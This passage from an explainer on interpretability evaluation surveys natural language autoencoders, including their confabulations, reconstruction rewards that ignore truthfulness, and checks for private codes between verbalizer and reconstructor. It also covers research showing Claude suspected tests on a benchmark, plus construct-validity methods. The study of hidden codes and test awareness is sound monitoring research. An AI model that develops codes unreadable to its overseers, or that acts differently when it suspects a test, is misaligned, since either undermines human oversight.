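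Leaving out hard cases raises the average score. Topic-model researchers do this openly when they report coherence for only the best-scoring share of topics. In one comparison, ContraTopic's coherence was 0.54 over the best-scoring 10% of its topics and 0.28 over the best-scoring 90%. An explainer that could decline to describe difficult features would also raise its average score, though this is an inference from the arithmetic.

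*Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (2024) warns that when the explainer and the scorer are the same model, the explainer might use a code that people can't read, or misunderstand a concept, and still score well because the scorer shares the code or the mistake. The paper gives this as a reason to use different models, not as an observed result. The risk is greater when the two train together, as the two halves of an NLA can, because training could then create a shared code that neither model started with.

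## Language models trained to write explanations that score well

The two halves of a natural language autoencoder (NLA) are trained together to raise an intrinsic score. Anthropic, which announced the method in May 2026, considers an explanation good "if it leads to an accurate reconstruction" of the activation. Tools of this kind matter more as models get better at solving problems without writing out their reasoning. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) gives this as one reason for Anthropic's growing interest in reading activations directly.

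### From activation to text and back

The verbalizer, the half that writes the explanation, is a copy of the model under study. Its prompt asks for a description of an activation in four or five short pieces of text, and the activation is inserted where the numbers for one token would normally be. The other half, the reconstructor, is a second copy that stops at the layer the activation came from. It receives only the explanation, not the text the model was reading. A final learned step turns the reconstructor's activation on the last token into an estimate of the original activation.

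Two plain copies can't learn this from scratch, because the verbalizer has never received an activation in place of a word and writes nonsense. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore first trained both copies on ready-made examples, a step called a warm start. They cut texts off at random points and asked Claude Opus 4.5 which features a language model would use to predict what comes next. For a text about Korean history that broke off at "Annals of the Jos", Claude wrote that the name of the dynasty had to be completed. The verbalizer learned to write such summaries from the activation at the cut, and the reconstructor learned to produce the activation from the summary. Claude saw only the text, so the summaries are guesses about what the model represents.

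After the warm start, nobody supplies descriptions. The verbalizer writes several explanations z of an activation h, and in the basic version of the method each one earns

reward = −‖h − AR(z)‖²

where AR(z) is the reconstructor's guess. Reinforcement learning makes the verbalizer more likely to write explanations like those with the highest rewards, while the reconstructor learns to make better guesses from the same explanations. The researchers track progress with FVE, as for SAEs, with AR(z) as the reconstruction. If always guessing the average activation gives an error of 0.8 and the NLA's error is 0.24, the FVE is 0.7. The warm start alone usually gives 0.3 to 0.4. Further training raised this to between 0.6 and 0.8, and each doubling of the number of training steps added roughly the same amount.

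The reward does not require readable text. In some early runs without a warm start, the explanations became garbled while FVE kept rising. The warm start gives the verbalizer a readable style, and a penalty based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence then discourages it from moving away from that style. The divergence measures how far the verbalizer's next-word probabilities have moved from those it had after the warm start. Even with the penalty, writing quality declined steadily during training.

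### Signs that the explanations became more informative

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested the explanations in five settings where they knew some of the information the activation should contain, such as a user's occupation when the conversation implies it. For NLAs trained on three Claude models, the explanations revealed more of this information as FVE rose. Some gains were small, such as the Claude Opus 4.6 NLA's improvement from 83% to 86% on a classification test. A language model that read the original text would probably do well on all five tests, so the tests are useful for comparing stages of training but don't show that anyone needs an NLA for these tasks.

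FVE was a reasonable guide to how informative the explanations were within each training run, but a poor one across models. The Opus NLA had the lowest FVE of the three but did best on four of the five tests, although differences between the models themselves may explain this.

They also looked for a private code between the verbalizer and the reconstructor. Shuffling the parts of an explanation, paraphrasing it or translating it into French lowered FVE only slightly, and the drop did not grow during training. Translation would have broken a code that depended on exact wording. In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, Denamganaï (2026) tested for a code by replacing the reconstructor with one that had never trained with the verbalizer. For an NLA on the model Qwen2.5-7B, the replacement was as good as the original at matching explanations to descriptions of the conversation.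 For one on Gemma-3-12B, the original did better in one version of the test, so that verbalizer and reconstructor had apparently developed some shared conventions.

### False claims that stay close to the subject

NLA explanations often contain made-up details (confabulations). Given a text about Korean historical records, the Opus NLA named a chronicle that the text never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had a language model split explanations into claims and check each against the text. Claims about the general theme were right more often than claims about names or details, and most false claims were still related to the subject. Claims that reappeared in the explanations of neighbouring tokens were also more likely to be true.

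The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat throughout training, although training might be expected to remove claims that don't help rebuild the activation. To test whether false claims help, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted claims one at a time and measured how much the reconstruction worsened. Deleting true claims did more damage on average than deleting false ones, but deleting a false claim related to the text did more damage than deleting an unrelated one. For example, a claim that names the wrong chronicle from the right dynasty evidently still improves the reconstruction. The results were noisy for individual texts.

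### An autoencoder started on false statements

Denamganaï cites a more drastic experiment on Qwen2.5-7B. Researchers trained an NLA in the usual way, except that for the warm start they asked Claude for statements that were related to each text but entirely false. For comparison, they trained a second NLA with ordinary summaries.

In this experiment, a statement is plausible if it is objectively true of the text. For a passage about greyhounds, "the text is about dogs" is plausible and "the text is a recipe" is not. The researchers avoided the word "true" because it might suggest that a statement correctly describes the model's computation, which they could not check. Unlike plausibility as defined earlier, this sense doesn't depend on whether a reader finds the statement convincing.

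| | Ordinary warm start | False warm start |
|---|---|---|
| FVE after the warm start | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| FVE at the end of training | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Plausible statements after the warm start | 21% | 0.08% |
| Plausible statements at the end of training | 7.6% | 0.7% |

The two NLAs ended with almost the same FVE, although 99.3% of the second one's statements were implausible and the first one's were about ten times as likely to be plausible. The ordinary NLA's statements also became less plausible during training as its score rose. The judge, Claude Opus 4.8, could give partial credit, so the percentages are best read as average marks.

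Training did remove useless text. In another run, every summary in the warm start ended with the same sentence calling for the destruction of Carthage. That sentence disappeared from the explanations within 100 of about 780 training steps. Explanations have limited space, and a sentence that never changes takes up some of it without helping the reconstructor tell one activation from another. False statements can help if they vary with the text. For example, a reconstructor could learn that the claim "this is a book about exercise" tends to appear when the text is an advertisement for exercise equipment.

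Even when told to write only falsehoods, Claude almost always quoted the last word of the text correctly. The final part of an explanation describes that word and matters most for reconstruction. An NLA whose warm start used only this part reached an FVE of 0.67. Much of the false explanations' high score may therefore come from this small part, and errors in the rest may barely lower it.

Nobody would start a real NLA this way, and the experiment used one small model and a fifth of the usual number of documents. The ordinary NLA's low plausibility is also not typical of larger models. For the Opus NLA, 64% of claims about themes and 24% of claims about details were plausible. But its FVE was 0.61, lower than either NLA's in the table, so choosing among the three by FVE would have ruled out the most truthful one.

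Denamganaï proves that no better version of the reconstruction score could fix this. If a verbalizer swaps the words "dog" and "cat" in everything it writes, and the reconstructor swaps them back before guessing, every reconstruction stays the same, and so does every score computed from the reconstructions. But a person reading the explanation of a text about greyhounds would read that it is about cats. The score depends on whether the verbalizer and reconstructor use words consistently with each other, while a reader also needs them to use words in the ordinary way.

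### Usefulness and unsupported claims rising together

Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, examined what happens in ordinary training. They trained NLAs by the standard method on Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-3-12B and Apertus-v1.5-8B. A language model then judged the explanations in three separate roles:

- Usefulness: the judge sees only the explanation and answers questions about the text's topic or grammar, picks its real continuation from ten candidates, or predicts whether the model will answer a request, refuse it or ask for clarification.
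- Source support: the judge sees the text and the explanation, and labels each claim as supported, contradicted or unsupported.
- Writing: the judge sees only the explanation and counts passages that are unclear, inconsistent or repetitive.

An explanation can do well on the usefulness questions just by conveying the general topic. Lek and colleagues therefore paired similar texts that give opposite answers to a question. "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book" contain the same words but differ on who lent it. The judge answered once with the right text's explanation and once with the other's, and the result is

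separation = log( p(correct answer | right explanation) / p(correct answer | other explanation) )

If these probabilities are 0.8 and 0.4, the separation is log 2, or about 0.69. An explanation that mentions only the lending of a book would score 0. The average separation started between 0.6 and 1.1, depending on the model, and rose to between 1.2 and 2.4 during training.

Most of that growth came from the other text's explanation, which made the judge more confident in the wrong answer. The benefit of reading the right explanation was smaller. With no explanation, the judge gave the correct answer a probability of one half. In Lek and colleagues' breakdown, the right explanation raised this to between 0.60 and 0.67 after the warm start, and to between 0.68 and 0.82 late in training (geometric averages). The later explanations carried more specific information but still left considerable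 doubt about questions with only two possible answers.

Unsupported claims became more common over the same period, by up to 11 percentage points. An index that combines their frequency with the number of writing defects correlated with FVE at 0.78 for Qwen, 0.96 for Gemma and 0.90 for Apertus. FVE rose as the explanations got worse, so it didn't reveal the decline. This doesn't show that better reconstruction causes worse explanations, because any two quantities that rise during training will be correlated. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found that the rate of false claims stayed flat, but they used different models and a different judge.

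An explanation can be useful even when most of its claims are false. For example, one text gave the real name of a performer known as Jonn Hart, and the explanation listed three possible names, all wrong. A reader would still learn that the text was about somebody's real name, which is enough to answer most questions about the text's topic or grammar.

### Why the reward depends only on an average

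Lek and colleagues also found a kind of true information that the standard reward ignores. An explanation usually fits many possible activations, but the reconstructor has to give a single guess. In the standard method, activations and guesses all have length 1. If μ is the average of the activations that fit the explanation, the smallest expected error is

2 − 2‖μ‖

The best possible reward therefore depends only on the length of that average, whatever else the explanation reveals.

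In their example, an activation is equally likely to point right (1, 0), left (−1, 0), up (0, 1) or down (0, −1). With no explanation, the average is (0, 0) and the expected error is 2. The explanation "horizontal" rules out half the possibilities, but right and left also average to (0, 0), so the error is still 2. Guessing "right", for instance, gives an error of 0 half the time and 4 the other half. "Horizontal" therefore scores no better than no explanation. The explanation "right or up" is equally informative because it also rules out half the possibilities, but it scores better. Its average is (0.5, 0.5), which has a length of about 0.71 and lowers the error to 0.59.

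Their alternative, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor the explanation together with a blurred copy of the activation, made by shrinking the activation and adding random noise. The reconstructor has to work out what the noise was. Suppose that the activation points right, but the blurred copy lies about midway between right and up. With no explanation, the reconstructor has to hedge between the two. The explanation "horizontal" rules out up, so the estimate moves towards the correct answer. The reward adds up the errors over many levels of noise:

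reward = −½ ∫ (average of ‖ε − ε̂‖²) dλ

Here ε is the noise, ε̂ is the reconstructor's estimate of it, and λ is the log signal-to-noise ratio, which runs from −8 (almost pure noise) to 8 (almost no noise). In the four-direction example, the reward is about log 2 higher for "horizontal" than for an explanation that gives no information, because "horizontal" halves the number of possible directions.

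The table compares the two methods. Unsupported claims include contradicted ones, and writing defects are counted per explanation. The response column gives the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, for predicting whether the model answers, refuses or asks for clarification. The score is averaged over these three kinds of response.

| Model | Method | Text questions | Response (F1) | Unsupported claims | Writing defects |
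|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Standard | 79.7% | 74.9 | 83.7% | 1.63 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Flow-NLA | 80.3% | 72.9 | 71.9% | 0.99 |
| Gemma-3-12B | Standard | 84.2% | 82.4 | 77.8% | 1.38 |
| Gemma-3-12B | Flow-NLA | 83.8% | 84.8 | 60.8% | 0.89 |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | Standard | 77.5% | 73.6 | 81.3% | 1.50 |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | Flow-NLA | 78.4% | 69.6 | 72.8% | 0.75 |

Flow-NLA was about as useful and made fewer unsupported claims on all three models, so the choice of intrinsic score affects how truthful the explanations are. The reason is less clear, because the four-direction example explains why the standard reward misses some true information but not why it would encourage false claims. Lek and colleagues acknowledge that the new reward can also favour unsupported wording, since it too depends only on how well the text helps to recover the activation. The methods also differed in other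 ways, including how the reconstructor was prepared. Even in the best case, more than 60% of the claims that the judge checked were unsupported.

### Identifying an activation without describing it

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that reconstruction tests the wrong property. Suppose an explanation links an activation to apologetic words such as "unfortunately" and adds that the model is choosing to break bad news gently. The first half helps identify the activation by distinguishing it from others, while the second describes what the activation does. If the first half is enough for the reconstructor, the second can be missing or false without affecting the score. Replacing the second half with "the model is estimating the reader's social class" would change the score only to the extent that the new words changed the reconstruction.

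This is the same gap as in OpenAI's example of the neuron that is active on full stops, where the explanation's score stays the same whether the neuron prepares a capital letter or counts sentences. The gap is harder to notice in NLAs because claims about the text and claims about the model's processing appear in the same fluent sentence. The deletion test removed only claims about the text, so it provides no evidence about descriptions of the model's processing.

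The best evidence against the argument comes from experiments in which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited explanations. In one, Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", which it normally ends with "rabbit". The NLA's explanation of the model's activation at the end of that line already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse and the carrots to cheese throughout the explanation, reconstructed an activation from each version, and added the difference to the model's real activation. About half the time, the model then ended the couplet with a rhyme about a mouse or a house.

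That edit might have worked just by promoting the word "mouse". A second experiment is harder to explain this way. The model's instructions contained a formula that rewarded even numbers, and when a user asked for an odd number, the model usually gave an even one. The researchers changed "rewarded" to "penalised" in the explanation and steered the model with the difference between the two versions. The model then gave odd numbers more often than after a random change to its activations, even though the edit added no odd numbers to the text. However, the behaviour was fragile and did not seem to occur through Anthropic's public interface.

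Šekrst and Geld accept these results but reply that the evidence came from steering the model, not from the reconstruction score. A wrong word that led the reconstructor to the same activation would have scored just as well. They add that the edited state could be a belief about rewards, a record of the instructions or a tendency towards certain answers, since all of these might respond in the same way. They seem right about what a high score can establish, but their conclusion that the score is completely insensitive to descriptions is too strong. Changing "rewarded" to "penalised" moved the reconstruction in a direction that affected the model's behaviour, so some descriptive words evidently carry information that the reconstructor uses.

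The gains in usefulness are weaker evidence against the argument. A reader who can predict that the model will refuse a request understands something about the model, in the sense used here. But an explanation could allow that prediction just by identifying the request as one for bomb-making instructions, without describing how the model decides to refuse.

Denamganaï tested more directly whether readers can recognise a correct account. Each test had one true description of a conversation and several false ones, which either described other conversations or changed one or two details of the true description. The score is the share of the gap that readers closed between a baseline with shuffled explanations and a perfect ranking. On Qwen, automated readers closed 58% to 74% of this gap when identifying the right conversation. When the false descriptions differed only in details, a language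 model reading the explanations closed 12% on Qwen and about 25% on Gemma, compared with 92% to 100% when it read the conversation itself. These descriptions concern the text, so the test doesn't separate identifying from describing in Šekrst and Geld's sense. It does show that an explanation can let readers identify a conversation without letting them reliably judge which details are true.

### Claims that the source text can't settle

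A claim with no support in the text may still be correct about the model. The NLA mentioned a rabbit at the end of the poem's first line, when the text so far had mentioned only a carrot. A judge comparing "the text is about a rabbit" with that text would call the claim unsupported, but the steering experiment suggests that the model was already preparing the rhyme. So the high rates of unsupported claims that Lek and colleagues found do not show that claims about the model's state are false equally often. Their judge excluded claims about hidden computation and predictions of later text, because the source text could not confirm or refute them.

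In another case, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The NLA's explanations described the user as a Russian speaker well before anything in the prompt suggested it. The explanations were probably wrong about the user but right about what the model had inferred, and they led the researchers to faulty training examples in which somebody had translated the prompts into English but left the answers in the original language.

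Because a verbalizer is a complete language model, it can also add a reasonable guess that fits the text but was not in the activation. Checking claims against the text would not catch this.

Explanations that mention a belief are the hardest to check. Anthropic reports that NLA explanations showed signs that Claude suspected a test on 26% of the problems in a coding benchmark, compared with less than 1% of real conversations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that such signs became rarer when they made test prompts more realistic or steered the model away from awareness of being tested, and more common when they steered it towards that awareness. Šekrst and Geld object that the signs would change in the same way if the model's internal state represented only the artificial style of the prompts. The explanations can also miss suspicion that the model states openly, as in a test of whether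 Claude would resort to blackmail, where it sometimes wrote that it suspected a test but the explanations of neighbouring tokens did not mention this.

Denamganaï found one question about a model's processing that can be checked: did the model pick its answer in a multiple-choice test because of a hint in the prompt? Running the model again without the hint gives the answer. On both Qwen and Gemma, a simple probe could find this information in the activation, but the NLA explanations never mentioned the hint, and readers recovered little of the information from them. FVE averages over all the variation in the activations, so an NLA can reconstruct most of it and still leave out the small part that answers a particular question.

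## How to validate a score before relying on it

Psychologists have the same difficulty with personality tests. Nobody can observe anxiety directly, so they have no correct values to compare an anxiety questionnaire's results with. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) explains how to gather evidence for a test's construct validity, which is the extent to which it measures the quality (the construct) that its users take it to measure.

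In one of their examples, a test has a correlation of 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. That correlation is enough for someone who only wants to predict sweaty palms. It doesn't show that the test measures proneness to anxiety, because the test might measure academic ambition instead. If it measures anxiety, its results should also agree with friends' ratings of how tense a person is and be unrelated to the person's career aims.

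An explanation score needs evidence that it agrees with other measures of the same thing, differs from measures of other things, and predicts an outcome that matters. Campbell and Fiske named the first two convergent and discriminant validity in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (1959), and argued that agreement is better evidence of validity when the methods are very different. Detection and fuzzing scores from the same scorer on the same texts use nearly the same method, so their agreement mostly shows reliability. Agreement between a detection score and people's predictions would be much stronger evidence of validity.

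A classic failure of discriminant validity is a 1930s test of social intelligence. Three of its parts correlated at only 0.23 to 0.31 with one another but at 0.29 to 0.48 with tests of general mental ability, so there was little sign that it measured anything separate from general ability. An explanation score could similarly fail by measuring how easy a feature is to describe, as fuzzing may have done in Paulo and Belrose's comparison with human accuracy. Comparing two explanations of the same feature rules out ease of description as the cause of a difference in scores, because the feature is the same for both.

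The outcome a score should predict depends on how the score will be used. A score that predicts how well readers can locate a feature's activity needs separate evidence before anyone uses it to choose features for steering.

Human performance may also be a flawed standard, but a measure can become better than the standard first used to validate it. Cronbach and Meehl's example is the thermometer, which people first trusted because it roughly agreed with their sense of touch. It later replaced touch as the standard because different observers got the same readings and the melting points of materials came out nearly constant. An explanation score could likewise become better than the human tests that first supported it, but showing this would take similar evidence. Psychologists often skip such validation. According to Schimmack, in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, the construct validity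 of many popular measures is unknown.

### Disturbing the model and damaging the explanation

*The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI* (Hedström, Bommer and colleagues, 2023) introduced MetaQuantus, an early tool for testing heatmap scores. It disturbs the image or the network's weights. A score should hardly change if the disturbance is too small to alter the model's prediction, and should change clearly if the prediction changes.

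None of the ten scores that Hedström and colleagues tested was perfect. On a large collection of photographs, Faithfulness Correlation kept only about a third of its rankings of three explanation methods after tiny disturbances, which is no better than ranking them at random. Pixel-Flipping, which is supposed to measure the same property, kept about 71%. The Pointing-Game score, which checks whether the most important pixel in a heatmap lies on the object, rarely fell when it should have. When a disturbance of the weights changed the prediction, the score fell in fewer than 3% of cases. Hedström and colleagues suspect that this is because large objects are easy to hit whatever the quality of the heatmap.

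Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, damaged the explanations instead. Suppose a neuron is active only on pets, and the test pictures show two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The explanation "animals" is too broad but has a perfect recall of 1, because every picture that activates the neuron shows an animal. "Dogs" is too narrow but has a perfect precision of 1, because every picture of a dog activates the neuron. Intersection over union (IoU) divides the number of pictures that both activate the neuron and fit the explanation by the number that do either or both. It is 1 for "pets", 0.67 for "dogs" and 0.5 for "animals", so only the correct explanation gets a perfect score.

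Two tests apply this idea, starting from labels that show which inputs contain a concept. Removing half the labels imitates an explanation that is too narrow, and doubling their number by adding random ones imitates one that is too broad. To pass each test, a score has to fall by more than 0.001, on a scale from 0 to 1, for over 90% of neurons. Five of the 18 scores passed both tests on real and simulated neurons: correlation, cosine similarity, F1, IoU and AUPRC (the area under a curve of precision against recall).

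The table gives results for real neurons, except in the last column, which comes from a separate test on neurons with known concepts. In that column, 1 means every correct explanation scored above every wrong one, and guessing gives about 0.

| Score | Falls when too narrow | Falls when too broad | Known concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 99.4% | 99.9% | 0.88 |
| Cosine similarity | 99.5% | 99.3% | 0.87 |
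| AUPRC | 95.6% | 99.5% | 0.84 |
| F1 | 93.7% | 99.8% | 0.81 |
| IoU | 93.6% | 99.8% | 0.81 |
| Precision | 45.7% | 99.8% | 0.80 |
| Balanced accuracy | 98.7% | 53.7% | 0.80 |
| Area under the ROC curve | 95.0% | 59.2% | 0.77 |
| Recall | 98.7% | 0% | 0.67 |
| Correlation, top-and-random texts | 87.8% | 60.3% | 0.66 |

Most of the failures occur because concepts are rare. Suppose a feature is active on 10 texts out of 10,000, and an explanation matches those 10 and 10 inactive ones. Half of its matches are wrong, but its balanced accuracy is 0.9995 because it correctly excludes 9,980 of the 9,990 inactive texts. Its IoU is 0.5 and its correlation is about 0.71.

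This matters because detection scores usually report accuracy on equal numbers of active and inactive texts, which amounts to balanced accuracy. The last row shows the sampling method used in the original simulation score. Its poor result may be partly because the top-and-random version used only 50 inputs per neuron.

These tests are easy to pass. A fall of only 0.001 counts as a pass, though van der Ben and colleagues found that scores can change by far more than that from one sample of texts to another. Random labels are also a crude kind of damage, but Oikarinen and colleagues got nearly the same results when they used real, broader categories.

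### Faults that one number hides

Puri and colleagues compared simulation scores with their own *FADE* measures on explanations of neurons in Llama-3.1-8B. The explanations came from a model trained on descriptions with high simulation scores. The top 10% by simulation score were only slightly better than average on clarity and responsiveness, and they were worse on purity, meaning that the neurons were more likely to respond strongly to things unrelated to their explanations.

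Using several measures together can also help diagnose a fault. One feature was active on the phrase "under someone's belt", but its description was only "belt". Responsiveness and purity were high because the description was close to the right idea, but clarity was low because new sentences about belts did not activate the feature.

The choice of measure can change the conclusion about which SAE is better. In *SAEBench*, a score based on detection improved as the dictionary grew, but Puri and colleagues found that all four of their measures fell when the dictionary grew from 16,000 to 65,000 features, with clarity dropping from 0.57 to 0.46. They suggest that narrower features are harder to describe precisely. They did not test whether their measures predict what readers can do. Clarity is also based on generated texts, and Oikarinen and colleagues found that such measures favour explanations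 that are too narrow.

An average over features hides a different fault, because it counts a feature that dominates the model's activity the same as one that hardly matters. Zhang and Wang begin with what an SAE is for, which in their view is to supply the basic units of an explanation. From this they derive five requirements:

- Each feature represents one concept.
- No two features represent the same concept.
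- The features together cover all the concepts.
- No feature is permanently inactive.
- Only a few features are active on any input.

Their new measure, DAME, tests the first requirement separately for features with different levels of dominance (a feature's average share of the total activation). A language model reads an explanation and ranks three texts by how strongly they should activate the feature. Random guessing would get the order right one time in six. Across more than 600 SAEs, the model got the order right 61.8% of the time for the most dominant quarter of features and 64.1% for the rest. The gap is small, and about a third of the SAEs did not show it.

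Dominant features were also more likely to have near-duplicates. In one SAE, one feature was active on "the" and another on possessives such as "whose". They were rarely active together, but adding either one's direction to the model's activations usually made the same next word more likely. A reader could have accurate explanations of both features and still not learn that they have similar effects.

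Zhang and Wang also tested DAME on 80 artificial features, using wrong explanations that swapped the texts with high and middling activations. DAME gave the correct explanation the higher score every time. A score that predicts activation on a scale did so for 67 features, and yes-or-no scores did so for at most 22. The test was bound to be hard for yes-or-no scores because the swap didn't change which texts were active. It therefore shows that DAME detects errors about activation strength, but doesn't show that DAME is the better score overall.

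### Checking the code and the claim

A good formula can give misleading results if the software that computes it is flawed. Chen's counting rule worked because of how a program chose the number of marks, a detail that someone who read only a paper would probably miss. *The Story is Not the Science* (Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026) introduces MechEvalAgent, a group of AI agents that review interpretability research by running its code as well as reading the report. The agents also try to repeat the results and apply the findings to new data or another model.

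In a trial on 30 projects, 20 by AI agents and 10 by people, human reviewers found 87 failures. MechEvalAgent found 67 of these and reported 51 others. It agreed with the reviewers on more than 80% of checklist items, but agreement fell to about 45% on average for versions of MechEvalAgent that could not run the code. One of the failures was a validation program that checked whether an answer was on a list, not whether it was valid for the task.

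Some of the 51 extra failures may be false alarms, because the study counted a failure if any of three runs reported it. The human reviewers also co-wrote the study, and each project had only one reviewer. Still, a human review took 2.2 hours on average, which is little time for a score that many researchers will use.

*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu et al., 2026) argues that claims about how a model works should be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. Suppose a neuron in a translation model seems to choose the masculine form in Spanish because a sentence mentions a doctor. If every doctor in the training data is a man, the neuron could equally be responding to men. Both explanations fit the data, but they lead to different predictions for sentences about female doctors. Lee, Liu and colleagues judge that none of four common families of methods, including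 SAEs, currently meets all three standards.

### A plan for one invented score

Suppose a team invents a score called "match" that works like detection, with 100 texts per explanation, half of which activate the feature. The team wants to use it to choose which of two explanations of the same feature better helps readers predict where the feature will be active. Before starting, the team writes down this purpose and the conditions the score must meet.

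The conditions in the table are reasonable choices, not established standards, and all the results below are invented. The token counts assume 17,000 tokens for each set of 100 texts, which is Paulo and colleagues' estimate for detection.

| Test | Pass condition | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Repeatability | Intraclass correlation of at least 0.75 for the difference between two explanations | 34 million tokens |
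| Damaged explanations | Score falls for at least 90% of narrow versions and 90% of broad ones | 20 million tokens, 7 hours of checking |
| Shuffled explanation | Average score within 0.02 of chance (0.5) | 10 million tokens |
| Known answer | Correct description scores highest of five for at least 80% of features | 26 million tokens, 25 hours of writing |
| User task | Higher-scoring explanations improve predictions, with a 95% confidence interval above zero | 96 hours of participants' time |
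| User task after optimisation | Optimised explanations improve predictions over ordinary ones, with an interval above zero | 184 million tokens, 96 hours of participants' time |

To test repeatability, the team scores two explanations for each of 200 features five times, changing the texts, their source and the wording of the scorer's instructions each time. It changes all three together because holding only one constant may not reduce the variation much. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, conclusions about circuits flipped at a rate of 0.73 under reasonable changes to the analysis, and holding the most influential choice constant lowered that rate by only 0.14.

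Suppose the intraclass correlation r is 0.50. If the errors are independent, averaging k runs raises it to

k·r / (1 + (k − 1)·r)

Three runs give 1.5/2, or 0.75, which is just enough. From then on, every score is an average of three runs and takes three times as much computation.

Next, the team writes a narrower and a broader version of each of 200 explanations, such as "harbour seals" and "animals" for "seals, the sea animal". Someone has to check that each original is about right, since otherwise an altered version might be an improvement. Suppose the score falls for 96% of the narrower versions but only 58% of the broader ones, probably because few of the random inactive texts mention any animal. The team replaces half of those texts with near misses, such as texts about otters, and the figure for broader versions rises to 93%. Replacing the texts changes how the score is calculated,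 so the team has to repeat the first test.

The shuffled test gives each feature another feature's explanation. An average of 0.60 would mean the scorer was using information other than the explanation, such as the traces Chen found. The team would have to find the source of that information before continuing.

To get known answers, the team invents features. The score needs only texts and activations, so a simple rule can supply the activations, for example "active on sea mammals, except in the first sentence of a text". Someone who did not design the score writes 100 such rules, each with one correct description and four plausible wrong ones. Random guessing would pick the correct description 20% of the time. A pass shows that the score can distinguish a correct description from wrong ones when a correct one exists, but real features may not have a simple description.

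The user task is the first test of whether the score tracks understanding. Participants read one explanation of a feature and mark which of 20 new texts activate it, including some texts with weak activations. Suppose the benefit of the higher-scoring explanation varies between features with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, and the team wants an 80% chance of detecting an average benefit of 5 points. The team needs about (2.8 × 15/5)², or 71, features. With 72 features, two explanations of each, ten readers per explanation and four minutes per reading, the task takes 96 hours of participants' time. The team also checks whether choosing the longer explanation works as well, in which case the score adds little.

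*The Standard Interpretable Model* (2026) argues that researchers can check formal properties of interpretability without users, and that user studies are for claims about what people can predict or change. This team's claim is about readers, so it needs to test its explanations with readers. A team that wanted explanations only as input to another program could test that program's performance instead.

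In the last test, the explainer writes 50 drafts for each of 72 new features and keeps the one with the highest score. Because some drafts win by luck, the team rescores the winners on fresh texts, then gives them to new participants. Suppose the score is still 0.10 higher than for ordinary explanations, but readers' accuracy rises by only 1 point, with a confidence interval from −2.5 to 4.5. The team can then use the score to compare ordinary explanations, but it has no good evidence that picking the best of 50 drafts helps readers. The team should also repeat the user task when it moves to a new kind of model or text, since topic coherence stopped tracking readers' judgements after such changes.
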